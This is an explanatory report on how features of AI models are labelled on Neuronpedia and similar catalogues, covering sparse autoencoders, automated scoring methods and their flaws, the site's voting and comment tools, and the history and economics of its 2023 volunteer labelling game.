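# Crowdsourced labels for the features of AI models: participation, quality and disagreement

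## Features, labels and what makes a label right

A feature label is a short text that describes what one internal component of an AI model responds to. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work inside, use these labels to find components worth examining closely. Since 2023, anyone has been able to browse these components on the website Neuronpedia. Language models write nearly all of the site's labels, which it calls "explanations", but visitors can also add their own, vote and comment.

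AI models have far too many components for people to label them all by hand. By March 2025, Neuronpedia held more than 60 million components from 11 models and more than 50 million labels, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), by its founder Johnny Lin. Spending one minute on each of 50 million labels would take one person about 400 years, working 2,000 hours a year. Studies that inspect components by hand usually cover around a hundred, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

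### Neurons, features and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes lists of numbers layer by layer, then predicts the next token. A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it takes on a given token. For example, a neuron might have a high activation on full stops and an activation near zero on other tokens.

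Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to the way models store a vast number of concepts, each as a combination of neurons. In an invented example, text about cats gives neuron A the value 2 and neuron B the value 1, while text about contracts gives A the value 1 and B the value 2. Both neurons respond to both subjects, but the combination 2A − B is 3 for cats and 0 for contracts, and 2B − A is 0 for cats and 3 for contracts. Each combination is a direction in the model's internal activity. Researchers call a direction a feature when they treat it as one unit of meaning. They label single neurons too, so they often use "feature" for both.

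To find useful directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes the model's list of numbers x at one layer, turns it into a much longer list f of feature activations, and then rebuilds the original from f. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises activity in f, so the SAE learns to manage with few active features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input. Kim and colleagues give two simple examples: a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Most people would label them "mathematics" and "misspellings".

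SAEs account for much of the growth in the number of features. An SAE commonly has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. SAE features tend to be less polysemantic than neurons, though researchers still disagree about how often either has a single meaning.

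An annotator, whether a person or a language model, judges a feature mainly by its top activations, the passages on which it responds most strongly, with the responsive tokens highlighted. Sometimes the pattern is obvious, as with a feature on Neuronpedia from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B whose automated label begins "instances of the word 'explain' and its variations". In other cases, more than one label fits. If a feature's top activations are "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", with "cat" highlighted each time, the label could be "the word 'cat'" or "cat with a color before it". The second is more exact, so a good scoring method should rate it higher.

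### How automated labels and their scores work

Automated labelling at scale began in 2023 with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, and then scored its own work. Later researchers applied the method to SAE features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a version with all its settings:

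1. Run the model on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, record the feature's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them, numbers included, to GPT-4, which proposes a label.
3. Give the label to a second language model, the simulator, along with ten other fragments: five on which the feature is highly active and five random ones. Working from the label, the simulator predicts the activation on each token.
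4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

This Pearson correlation is called the simulation score. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the actual values, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. OpenAI found that few of the first labels scored well. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI judged GPT-4's labels worse than those that humans wrote.

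Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to predict the feature's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tests. In detection, a judge model reads the label and some whole passages, and decides which passages should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether those are the tokens that should activate the feature. With the same mid-sized model as judge, they estimated that detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

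The simulator or judge behind all of these scores is an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect its skill at guessing more than the quality of the label, as Feldhus and Kopf point out. A label's score can also change with the passages used to test it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the whole procedure with fresh random draws of activating passages from the same body of text. They measured how far features kept their relative scores from draw to draw, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and anything under 0.5 is poor. Simulation scores had a consistency of about zero on both models they tried. Average scores hardly changed, so averages alone don't reveal this instability. Rewording the labels reduced consistency much less (to 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation), which suggests that the choice of passages matters more than the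 choice of words.

### Why "the word 'cat'" can win

Lin found a more systematic fault while building a labelling game for Neuronpedia, and he illustrated it with the cat feature. He reported that the label "the word 'cat'" often outscored "cat with a color before it". He blamed the scoring method, which often failed to account for the context around a token.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the test passages are "the blue cat slept", "a white cat ran", "her black cat purred" and, as the random text, "rain fell all day". The true activation is 10 on each "cat" and 0 on the other 13 words. Given the label "the word 'cat'", the simulator predicts exactly these values. Given the longer label, it predicts 10 on each "cat" but also 5 on each colour word, because the label mentions colours.

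| Words (all numbers invented) | True activation | Predicted from "the word 'cat'" | Predicted from "cat with a color before it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" after a colour (3 words) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The colour itself (3 words) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All other words (10 words) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score on these 16 words** | | **1.00** | **0.88** |
| Added: "cat" with no colour (3 words) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Added: the words around it (9 words) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
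| **Score on all 28 words** | | **0.66** | **0.88** |

The vaguer label scores higher in the first test because every "cat" in the sample happens to follow a colour. The longer label's extra precision therefore doesn't improve its score, and the simulator's poor use of that label lowers it. Adding three passages such as "the cat sat down", on which the feature stays at zero, puts the longer label ahead.

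Real features behave the same way. Gao and colleagues describe one from OpenAI's earlier work that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. They explain the problem in terms of recall, the share of the feature's activating passages that fit the label, and precision, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. The label "stop" has excellent recall but poor precision, and the usual score depends mostly on recall. They expect the failure to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

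Detection has the same problem when the contrasting passages are random text. If the judge must tell three passages that mention coloured cats from three random ones, both cat labels get full marks. If the three contrasting passages mention cats without a colour, the label "the word 'cat'" matches all six, and its precision falls to one half. Paulo and colleagues concede that random text seldom contains the word in question, so it cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. The remedy is to choose contrasting passages that nearly fit the label.

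Labels have scored poorly in tests that measure both precision and recall. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels for the 0.6% of GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained. Even these labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

### Four ways a label can be wrong

The label "the word 'cat'" is too broad because it covers passages that don't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, a feature from Google's Gemma 2 9B whose label on Neuronpedia was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". When a language model wrote text to fit that label, it produced a line about HTML buttons, and the feature's activation was zero. Text written from the paper's own label, which named the programming language Dart and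 some of its libraries, activated the feature strongly. A broad label also leaves readers unable to tell one feature from another, and *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) shows that even a true label may fit many features equally well.

A label can also be too narrow, as "black cat" would be for a feature that responds to cats of any colour. Labelling from top activations can lead to this mistake because they show only the extreme end of a feature's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues had a language model label one feature from its top activations alone, and the label described buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A second label, based on passages from the full range of activations, added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. In the detection test, the judge was right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93%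 with the wider one. Wider sampling can also make a label worse. For a feature that responds to descriptions of food, the full range produced a confused label about prepositions and quantities, and the judge scored 54%, close to chance. The top activations produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 89%.

An annotator often cannot tell whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Neuronpedia shows two automated labels for one feature of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, beside a text fragment about a "% stock". One label describes numeric percentages, especially in finance, and the other describes fixed-rate securities and related calculations. Both fit the fragment, but the second is too narrow if the feature also activates on a percentage in a weather report, and the first is too broad if it does not. A label is contested when annotators offer incompatible alternatives like these, and, as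 Kim and colleagues stress, SAE features have no true label to check them against.

A label for a polysemantic feature may be accurate but cover only one of the feature's meanings. Suppose the cat feature also responds, a little more weakly, to tyre sizes. "Cat with a color before it" would fit every top activation but miss the tyre sizes. No sensible category includes both, so the feature needs two labels rather than one broader label. In practice, the line between this error and narrowness is unclear. The Buffy feature could have two meanings or could simply respond to the letters "buff", and annotators could reasonably disagree about which. Kim and colleagues also allow for features whose activating passages share no coherent pattern. A low score on one of these is due to the feature, not the annotator.

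The remaining error is a label that doesn't suit its purpose. Nearly all labels describe what triggers a feature, which is enough for some uses. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector of AI-written text that can justify each verdict with the labels of the features that contributed most. A student accused of cheating would want to know what in the essay activated those features. But someone who wants to steer a model, which means forcing a feature's activation up to change what the model writes, needs to know how the feature affects the output, and the trigger may be a poor guide to that. OpenAI noted that a neuron active on full stops might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. Similarly, the cat feature might make the model write more about cats or only make "purred" a more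 likely next word, and its top activations would look the same in both cases.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but raising it pushes the model towards the concept of war. The feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which explains both facts, but an annotator who knew only one would not be led to the other. The paper also compares trigger-based and output-based labels for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed tests of both kinds. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects of the feature and gave a fuller account together. For another 23, the output-based label was more general, and for the remaining 13, the labels had no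 clear connection. Earlier, Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons with high-scoring labels and found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels implied.

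## Stars, comments, lists and votes: how the tools work and how much they are used

Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page, where users can vote, comment, add their own labels or have a language model generate another. They can also bookmark features and sort them into lists. The site took this form in early 2024, when it closed a game in which players labelled neurons and began hosting SAEs for researchers. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) said that the new sharing and curation tools "might better enable consensus building and collaboration".

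To agree on a label, users would need to see what others think of it and what evidence they base that on. Most of the tools record only part of this information.

### The labels on a feature page

Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, uses a feature in layer 6 of GPT-2 as its example. The labels are at the top left of the feature's page. The rest of the page is a dashboard with the feature's top activations, some statistics and two lists of tokens, "positive logits" and "negative logits". The feature makes tokens in the first list more likely to come next and tokens in the second less likely, so the page gives some evidence of how the feature affects the model's output as well as what activates it.

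A tag under each automated label names the method and the model that produced it. The tag "oai_token-act-pair" marks OpenAI's method, which gives the model each token paired with its activation. Neuronpedia's newer method, "np_acts-logits-general", gives the model 24 tokens around the point of highest activation and few instructions, on the view that a capable model needs little guidance. The tags matter, since two labels for the same feature may differ only because the models were given different material.

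Some labels also have a score of up to 100, which readers can click to see the details of the test, but others have none. For example, Neuronpedia shows two automated labels for one GPT-2 feature, "phrases related to a list of items or attributes" and "lists or categories of related items or concepts", both marked "No Scores". A reader who wants to compare them has to go back to the passages.

### Stars, lists and comments

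Users star a feature to bookmark it. They may want to find it again because its label is exact, because the label looks wrong and deserves a second look, or just because the feature is funny. A star applies to the feature and not to any of its labels, so it cannot show which label a user prefers, and a count of stars would measure only interest in the feature.

Lists carry more information. According to Neuronpedia's *Lists & Embed Lists*, a list has a title and an optional description, and each feature on it can have a note. The features may come from different SAEs or models. The guide's example is a list of "movie sentiment" features from layer 8 of GPT-2. Putting similar features side by side can expose labels that are too broad, because readers soon notice when one label would fit them all.

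A user who adds a feature to a list called "movie sentiment" may not be endorsing that description. The user could be adding it as a counterexample or to ask whether it belongs, which would be clear only from the note. Lists are also hard to count, because a "quick list" holds all its feature IDs in the web address, so a researcher can share one without creating a list on the site.

Researchers used lists in their published work from the start. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reported that Joseph Bloom had made "extensive use" of them in a recent post. This was probably *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024), which characterises features by the statistics of their effects on output tokens. A post like that can discuss a few examples and link to a list of the others. But Bloom and Lin ran the platform. For outsiders, the announcement only suggested a use, naming another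 research post in which lists could have been useful.

Users can leave comments on features and lists to explain, for example, that a label fits the top activations but not the weaker ones, or that a feature seems to have two meanings. None of the other tools on the page is designed for this kind of reasoning. However, a comment does not change the label. Someone reading the page will see both, but a program that collects thousands of labels cannot easily use a comment such as "only true in French".

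### Votes, written labels and generated labels

A vote applies to a particular label. It records that a user preferred that label, but not why or which passages the user had looked at. Someone who votes for "cat with a color before it" may think that "the word 'cat'" is false or only that it is less exact. When several labels express the same idea, votes for that idea may also be split among them. On Neuronpedia, for example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B has three automated labels, "references to lists of recommendations or suggestions", "Curated or recommended lists" and "list selections". A label may also have no votes because nobody has read it.

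Users who like none of the labels can write their own. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* says the site may publicly credit votes and new labels to a username, and may export contributed labels, without email or IP addresses, for researchers to analyse. A username is weak evidence of who made a contribution, because users can change theirs at any time and the policy invites anyone who feels "paranoid" to log in with a throwaway account. The terms forbid abuse of the voting system, but votes are counted by account, and one person could have several accounts.

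The username is more misleading on labels that a user has only requested. Under the heading "New Auto-Interp", a user can choose a method and a model and press "Generate". The model writes a label, and the page adds "Triggered by" and the username. Neuronpedia shows the result on a feature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has three labels:

- "Lists", by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash;
- "lists of items or examples in a specific format", by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini;
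- a longer one by OpenAI's o4-mini, about phrases in users' questions that request a list, with "actresses" among its sample tokens.

The same user triggered the second and third labels but wrote neither. Requesting them was still useful, because the longest label is much more testable than "Lists". Many other automated labels carry the credit "Triggered by @bot", apparently an account that the site uses for labelling in bulk. Anyone who counted human-written labels by looking for usernames would therefore include many that models wrote.

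### Live tests

The live test lets users produce new evidence about a feature, whereas the other tools collect opinions about evidence already on the page. A user types in some text, the site runs the model on it, and the page shows how strongly the feature activates on each token. The developers added the test because top activations can be misleading, and they called it a crucial part of checking whether a researcher has understood a feature.

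Their demonstration used a GPT-2 feature that seemed to be about *Star Wars*. They entered a sentence about the characters Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature activated on the names. This result fits the label "Star Wars", but it would fit "characters in science fiction" equally well. Testing a sentence about *Star Trek* would help distinguish the two. As with the cat feature, the most informative test is a near miss, which the user has to think of.

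A weakness of the live test is that the site doesn't save its results. The site stores the results of searches and steering so that it can show them again without recomputing them, but a one-off activation test takes so little computation that its result isn't stored. If ten visitors try the same sentence on the same feature, the eleventh can't see what they found unless one of them has written a comment. The test also measures only activation. To check a claim about how a feature affects the model's output, users need the site's separate steering tool, and others can't browse the results there unless the person who ran the test shares a link.

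### How much people use the tools

The number of features on Neuronpedia has grown far beyond what visitors could inspect. The site hosted more than 600,000 feature pages in early 2024 and 60 million by March 2025. Its home page listed more than 40 models in November 2026, up from 11 in March 2025.

Participation is much harder to measure. In the announcement of the 2025 totals, Lin reported that people had submitted over 10,000 labels during the 2023 game, or about one for every 5,000 labels on the site. Lin also gave totals for models, features, labels and activations, but not for votes, comments, lists or labels that people have written since the game ended.

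The data needed for such a count exist. According to the project's documentation, as copied by the software index ecosyste.ms, the database holds users, lists, features and labels. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes a public interface to all of the site's data. Bulk downloads are available for some SAEs, and for others on request, usually within 48 hours. The totals the site has published are for machine-generated material. Ecosyste.ms recorded 794 stars in April 2026, but these are GitHub users' bookmarks of Neuronpedia's source code, not stars on features.

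Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma 2 9B feature about data availability in research shows what an untouched feature looks like. It has two automated labels and the notes "Not in Any Lists" and "No Comments". The same notes appear on the pages for a Llama feature labeled "references to datasets and their usability", a Gemma feature with two labels about the JSON data format, and the feature about requests for lists.

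Four pages out of more than 60 million are too few to estimate how often pages receive comments, and even a busy community would leave most pages empty. If 1,000 people each commented on 100 features, and no two people chose the same feature, they would reach 100,000 pages, or about one in 600. A better measure would be how often people comment on the features that researchers use, but nobody appears to have published one.

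Features that researchers use sometimes need better labels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) studies language models that grade summaries, and looks up the features that best separated high-scoring summaries from low-scoring ones. Of 140 distinct features in Google's Gemma 3, 113 had a label on Neuronpedia. Even one rough label from a volunteer would have been an improvement for the other 27. Few of the existing labels had much to do with judging summaries, and many were about numbers or code.

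In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to label features directly from their directions, without using any passages. They took their training examples from Neuronpedia, but the labels varied substantially in reliability, so they had a language model judge whether each feature's passages shared a coherent pattern, whether the label was specific, and how consistently the passages supported it. They trained on as many as 48,000 labels from a single SAE. Votes could have done this filtering only if users had voted on tens of thousands of features in that SAE, and there is no sign of voting on anything like that scale.

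### The 1.3 million "community explanations"

In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced an addition under the headline "8.6M Neurons for 9 Models, 1.3M Community Explanations, and ICA Lens". The 1.3 million explanations may not be volunteer work, because "community explanations" could mean labels written by people or by models, and no published breakdown by author accompanies the headline.

People are very unlikely to have written most of these labels. The total is about 130 times what the game collected, and at a minute per label, one person would have needed eleven years of full-time work to write them. "Community" also has a looser meaning on the site. The home page uses it as a tag for certain releases, including ICA Lens, from a group of outside researchers, and the new collection of neurons, which it credits to Neuronpedia itself. The tag doesn't indicate that volunteers wrote anything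 by hand in either case.

Outsiders could have supplied this many labels by uploading them in bulk. When Lin released the site's code in 2025, he explained that researchers could export their own activations and labels, and Neuronpedia would add the files to its public datasets. One or two large sets of model-written labels would be enough to reach 1.3 million. This explanation is inferred from the numbers and from how the site works, and a breakdown of the labels by author could disprove it. Without that breakdown, the figure should not count as evidence of human participation.

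### One feature, two unrelated labels

Feature 43679 of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows what happens when labels conflict and nobody steps in. Neuronpedia gives it two:

- "phrases related to public ownership and community engagement";
- a description of form field labels, with "First Name", "Last Name", "Email" and "Phone" as examples.

Neither label is a broader or narrower version of the other. A researcher searching the site for features about local democracy could find this one through the first label, and a researcher studying web forms could find it through the second. The page doesn't show which label is right.

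The other evidence on the page does not help much. The feature is active on only 0.006% of tokens, and the page shows the message "No Known Activations" in place of its top activations. The tokens it promotes include "Renderer", "unaware", "chests" and "overwrite", which have no obvious connection with either label or with each other.

The wording suggests that language models wrote both labels. The second label begins "This neuron detects" and then gives a string of sample tokens. o4-mini's label for the list feature in the same SAE begins "The neuron detects" and also gives a string of sample tokens. If models did write both labels, the disagreement is between two language models, and the page shows no human contribution.

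A sensible next step would be a live test, in which a user pastes in a blank sign-up form and then a paragraph about a village-owned wind farm. Activity on the form alone would favour the second label, and activity on both might mean that the feature is polysemantic. A simpler possibility is that one model described the websites of campaign groups and local associations, while the other described the sign-up forms that those websites often contain. In that case, a third test with a form from an online shop would be more informative than either of the first two. The user would then have to post the results in a comment so that the next visitor does not need to repeat the tests.

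Some conflicts are milder. For a feature of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia has one automated label about "feedback or inquiries about content" and another about punctuation and formatting in web comments, blog posts and forums. The two models that wrote the labels were probably given similar passages, but the labels differ on whether the feature responds to what people write there or to the symbols around it. A vote between the labels would record which one users found more natural. Finding out which one predicts the feature's behaviour would require new text, such as a recipe with the same punctuation.

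### Other public catalogues

Neuronpedia is unusual in letting outsiders respond to labels. Other groups published large catalogues of neurons between 2024 and 2026, and they describe ways to search, browse or download the labels, but no way to correct them.

| Catalogue | Model | Who writes the labels | What outsiders can do about a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | More than 40 | Mostly language models, some users | Vote, comment, write or generate another |
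| Transluce | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | A language model trained for the task | Generate another with a released model |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AI agents | No correction tool described |
| Neuron Persona Library | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | No correction tool described |

The research group Transluce released the earliest of these three alternatives. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their model proposed 25 labels at a time, and a second model chose the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. They labelled strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, because the two can have different triggers. At about 4.6 cents per neuron, labelling them all would have cost around $21,000. They also released a model that writes such labels, so an outsider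 who doubts a label can generate another, but the original stays unchanged in the catalogue.

Such doubts can take a long time to emerge and may be published away from the label. Two years later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined a neuron in layer 28 of the same Llama model. The neuron adds the token "John" whether the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's label for it does not mention John. The label may be accurate, since it describes when the neuron activates. But anyone looking for this neuron by searching the catalogue for "John" would miss it. Shone and Dunlap reported the omission in a figure caption on a research blog. On Neuronpedia, they could have added a second label or a comment beside the first.

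*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire, used AI agents that run experiments on each neuron before describing it, so some of the checking happens during labelling. Given only a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the contrasting passages were random text, which made the test easier. The agents can catch some mistakes before publication, but a reader who finds one afterwards is in the same position as a reader of Transluce's catalogue.

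The *Neuron Persona Library* labels each of the 442,368 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by its effect on the model's answer to one question, "Who are you?" Its makers asked the question with each neuron forced up and then down, and had Claude Haiku 5.5 categorise the replies. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron forced up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. The makers warn that a neuron may act differently on other questions, and they say of the labels, "No human has checked them." Visitors can search the library and download it as a spreadsheet, so they could check the labels themselves, but they cannot record their findings on the site.

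## Why people contributed to Neuronpedia, during its labelling game and after

Neuronpedia's largest experiment with volunteer labelling was a game that ran from the summer of 2023 until early 2024. Players earned points and virtual hats, but no money. Lin hoped that millions of people would play it every day, like Wordle, and that some of them would go on to work on AI safety. He also wanted to use the labels, together with scores from a language model, to train models that could explain neurons accurately.

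### How the game worked

Each round showed the player one neuron, called a "puzzle", and its top activations, called "clues". The first set of puzzles came from layer 6 of GPT-2. Players could vote for an existing label, write their own or skip to the next neuron. The game scored each new label with OpenAI's simulation method and showed the player whether it had beaten the neuron's high score.

By the end of the beta test, Lin had turned the labelling into a role-playing game with pixel art, levels, potions and a leaderboard. Players wrote labels in "Explain Mode" and checked other people's in "Dig Mode". Digging earned them "Bones", a currency they could spend on items such as hats for their characters and pets.

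Lin gave players a point for skipping a neuron as well as for voting, so that a player who thought every label was wrong would not vote for one just to earn the point. One early player complained that this made the points "feel meaningless". It probably did make them a weaker measure of useful work, since the quickest way to collect points would have been to skip neurons without reading them. Skips were also hard to interpret, because a player might skip when the neuron had several meanings, when none of the labels fitted or out of boredom. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested a separate button for neurons that seemed to be a "polysemantic mess", and Lin agreed that the game needed something more informative than a skip.

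The game also favoured speed, moving on after a single vote because that felt more like a game. Players could cast further votes on the neuron's own page. At least two early players voted by accident because they didn't realise that clicking a label counted as a vote, and Lin then added a warning before each player's first vote. Players also saw the existing labels before writing their own, which reduced duplicates, but several worried that it would bias their answers.

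### What attracted players and what put them off

The best evidence about the players' motives is what they wrote to Lin in the first weeks. These early players were not typical members of the public. According to the project's Manifund fundraising page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin had at that stage announced the game only on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a common subject.

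Some players enjoyed the game. One called it addictive, and another wanted to try again after failing to beat a high score. Lin later said that some "very involved players" were also happy to contribute to AI safety, even if the game was less engaging than Zelda or Mario. Nobody surveyed the players, so there is no way to tell which motive was more common or which produced better labels.

Players also described why they left, or nearly did. One solved the first puzzle but gave up at the login screen, which accepted only GitHub accounts. Another had to log in to submit an answer, then found that the answer was gone. The same player had almost quit at the first puzzle, unsure whether the highlighted words had anything in common. Unlike a crossword clue, a polysemantic neuron may not have an answer that fits in a single label.

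Half of the passages came from a large collection of web pages, and one player objected that several looked like erotica. Lin built a filter that hid individual passages. Nearly every neuron had some passage that was explicit or looked explicit, so skipping those neurons would have left almost nothing to label. Lin left the filter off by default, because players who saw all the evidence would write more accurate labels.

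The most direct limit on participation was the cost of scoring. Each score cost about $0.24, which Lin paid personally, so at first players could submit only three new labels a day. One player reached the limit "just as I was starting to get into it". Lin soon raised it to ten and added a way to save drafts. Another player offered to keep writing labels without automatic scores, but admitted there was a realistic chance of forgetting about the site within a few weeks. A daily limit risks losing contributions from volunteers like this one, who may no longer be interested by the time they are allowed to do more.

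Scoring 10,000 labels at $0.24 each would cost $2,400, a small amount compared with the work of building the game. But a hundred people using their full daily allowance of ten labels would have cost $240 a day, and a million would have cost $2.4 million a day. The game could not have reached the audience Lin imagined without a much cheaper scorer or another way to judge the labels.

Dig Mode was one possible alternative to the automatic scorer, since players would do the judging. But when the game left beta, Lin had not yet connected the results of digging to the scores in Explain Mode. Lin also saw the delay as a drawback, because players' verdicts would arrive later, while the automatic scorer gave an answer at once. A player suggested scoring labels with simple text-matching rules instead of a language model. This could have worked for the many neurons that seemed to respond to specific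 words or phrases, but Lin did not have time to work out the details.

### How much the players produced

During the beta, players wrote more than 3,000 labels, cast more than 500 votes and verified more than 2,000 labels. The new labels would have been enough for about one per neuron in layer 6 of GPT-2, which has 3,072 neurons, if players had labelled only that layer and spread their labels evenly. Players cast only about one vote for every six labels they wrote, perhaps partly because few neurons had several labels to choose between in the early weeks. Writing a label, unlike voting, also gave players a chance to set a high score.

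The final total is less certain. Lin's 2025 figure was over 10,000 labels from users, but a Manifund update posted shortly before the game closed gave about 20,000 "explanations" and about 10,000 digs. The 20,000 may include labels written by GPT-4, because the update did not identify who wrote them. Lin's figure explicitly counts users' submissions, so it is safer to use.

Neither figure shows how many people took part. Ten enthusiasts could produce 10,000 labels by each writing ten a day for 100 days, but so could a thousand people who each wrote ten and never came back. The difference matters to anyone planning another volunteer project, because it determines whether they would need to find and keep a few committed people or constantly recruit new ones.

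### Did the players beat GPT-4?

Lin reported that half of the players' labels scored higher than GPT-4's. Taken at face value, this means the players and GPT-4 did about equally well, because if their labels were equally good, each would score higher about half the time.

The draw may also reflect which neurons players chose to label, and GPT-4 might have won more often on a random sample. Players could see the existing labels and skip any neuron, so they probably wrote their own mostly where GPT-4's looked weak. One early player came across a neuron whose automated label, "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings", clearly did not fit, but struggled to think of anything better.

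In another respect, the figure may understate how well the players did, because it counts every label, including beginners' first attempts. A catalogue could keep only the best label for each neuron. If three people labelled each neuron, and each had an independent one-in-two chance of beating GPT-4, at least one of them would beat it on seven neurons out of eight. But some of these wins would be luck, because choosing the highest of several unreliable scores favours labels that happened to suit the test.

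The game's scores were unreliable. Lin listed the scorer first among the game's flaws because it often favoured vague labels such as "the word 'cat'". Players who lost with an exact label and won with a vague one would have learned to write vague ones, so some of their success could reflect skill at getting high scores from the simulator. There is no record of how often this happened. Lin also explained on Manifund that the game did not rescore a neuron's labels when someone found a new text that strongly activated it, so two labels for one neuron could have scores based on different evidence.

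GPT-4's labels from 2023 were also easy to beat. OpenAI itself had judged them worse than human labels, and labelling methods have since improved. The research group EleutherAI later found that language models' labels for SAE features were similar to human ones, and the AI agents that Tigges and colleagues used are newer still. The game's result is therefore weak evidence about whether volunteers could beat current models.

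It does show that unpaid players could write labels that scored competitively with the best automated labels of the time. To find out whether the players' labels were actually better, Lin would have needed to assign neurons at random, hide GPT-4's labels until players had written their own, and test both sets on new passages that included near misses.

### Fun, usefulness and the end of the game

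Lin described a conflict between making the game fun and making it useful. The designer of an ordinary game can do whatever keeps people playing, such as supplying thousands of easy puzzles. But a language model can probably label the easiest neurons, so human effort is most useful on the hard ones, where players are most likely to feel stuck.

Wordle also has a definite solution, which makes winning satisfying and losing fair. Neuronpedia's players had no definitive answer to check their labels against, so they could not know whether a better label existed. A low score could seem unfair, and sometimes it was. Lin believed creative design could overcome these problems and planned contests, team play and achievements.

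People who considered funding the game also had doubts. Austin Chen gave it $2,500 through Manifund in 2023, mainly out of admiration for the website's quality and Lin's decision to build a working version before asking for money. Chen estimated that the work already done would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. But Chen was unsure whether the game was fun enough to spread by itself, and even less sure that it would help AI safety. Another commenter on Manifund, Anton Makiievskyi, asked why the network could not generate the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 already did, but its explanations weren't great, so Neuronpedia asked people to help. This was a good reason in 2023, but it weakened as automated labels improved.

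Lin closed the game in early 2024, after Joseph Bloom began helping to direct the project. Lin later said this was because the game was "catering to one facet of a specific research question", while the platform could help more researchers in other ways. Lin did not blame a shortage of players.

The number of features probably contributed to the decision. Around the same time, Lin and Bloom uploaded Bloom's SAEs, which were trained on a single small model and added about 295,000 feature pages. Players had written roughly 10,000 labels in about half a year. At that rate, they would have needed about 15 years to label each new feature once.

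Money and time may also have mattered. According to Manifund, the project had spent all its earlier grants by February 9, 2024, and Lin was paying for it personally while working more than 70 hours a week. Lin did every job on the site, from programming to fundraising, so work on the game left less time for research tools. The new plan soon attracted a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, *Announcing Neuronpedia* reported. The fund makes grants for reducing risks from advanced AI and other large-scale threats.

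Automated labelling also became much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. A language model could now label between about 40 and 280 features for the $0.24 it had cost to score one player's label. A new version of the game could also use cheaper scoring, but its players would be competing with automated labels that cost less than a cent each.

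### Credit and usefulness to one's own work

Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, a guide to the site's current tools, lists no game or leaderboard. People who label features now receive no points, and the main reward from the site itself is public credit by username. Those who want that credit have to choose their account with care, because Neuronpedia cannot merge a throwaway account with a real one later.

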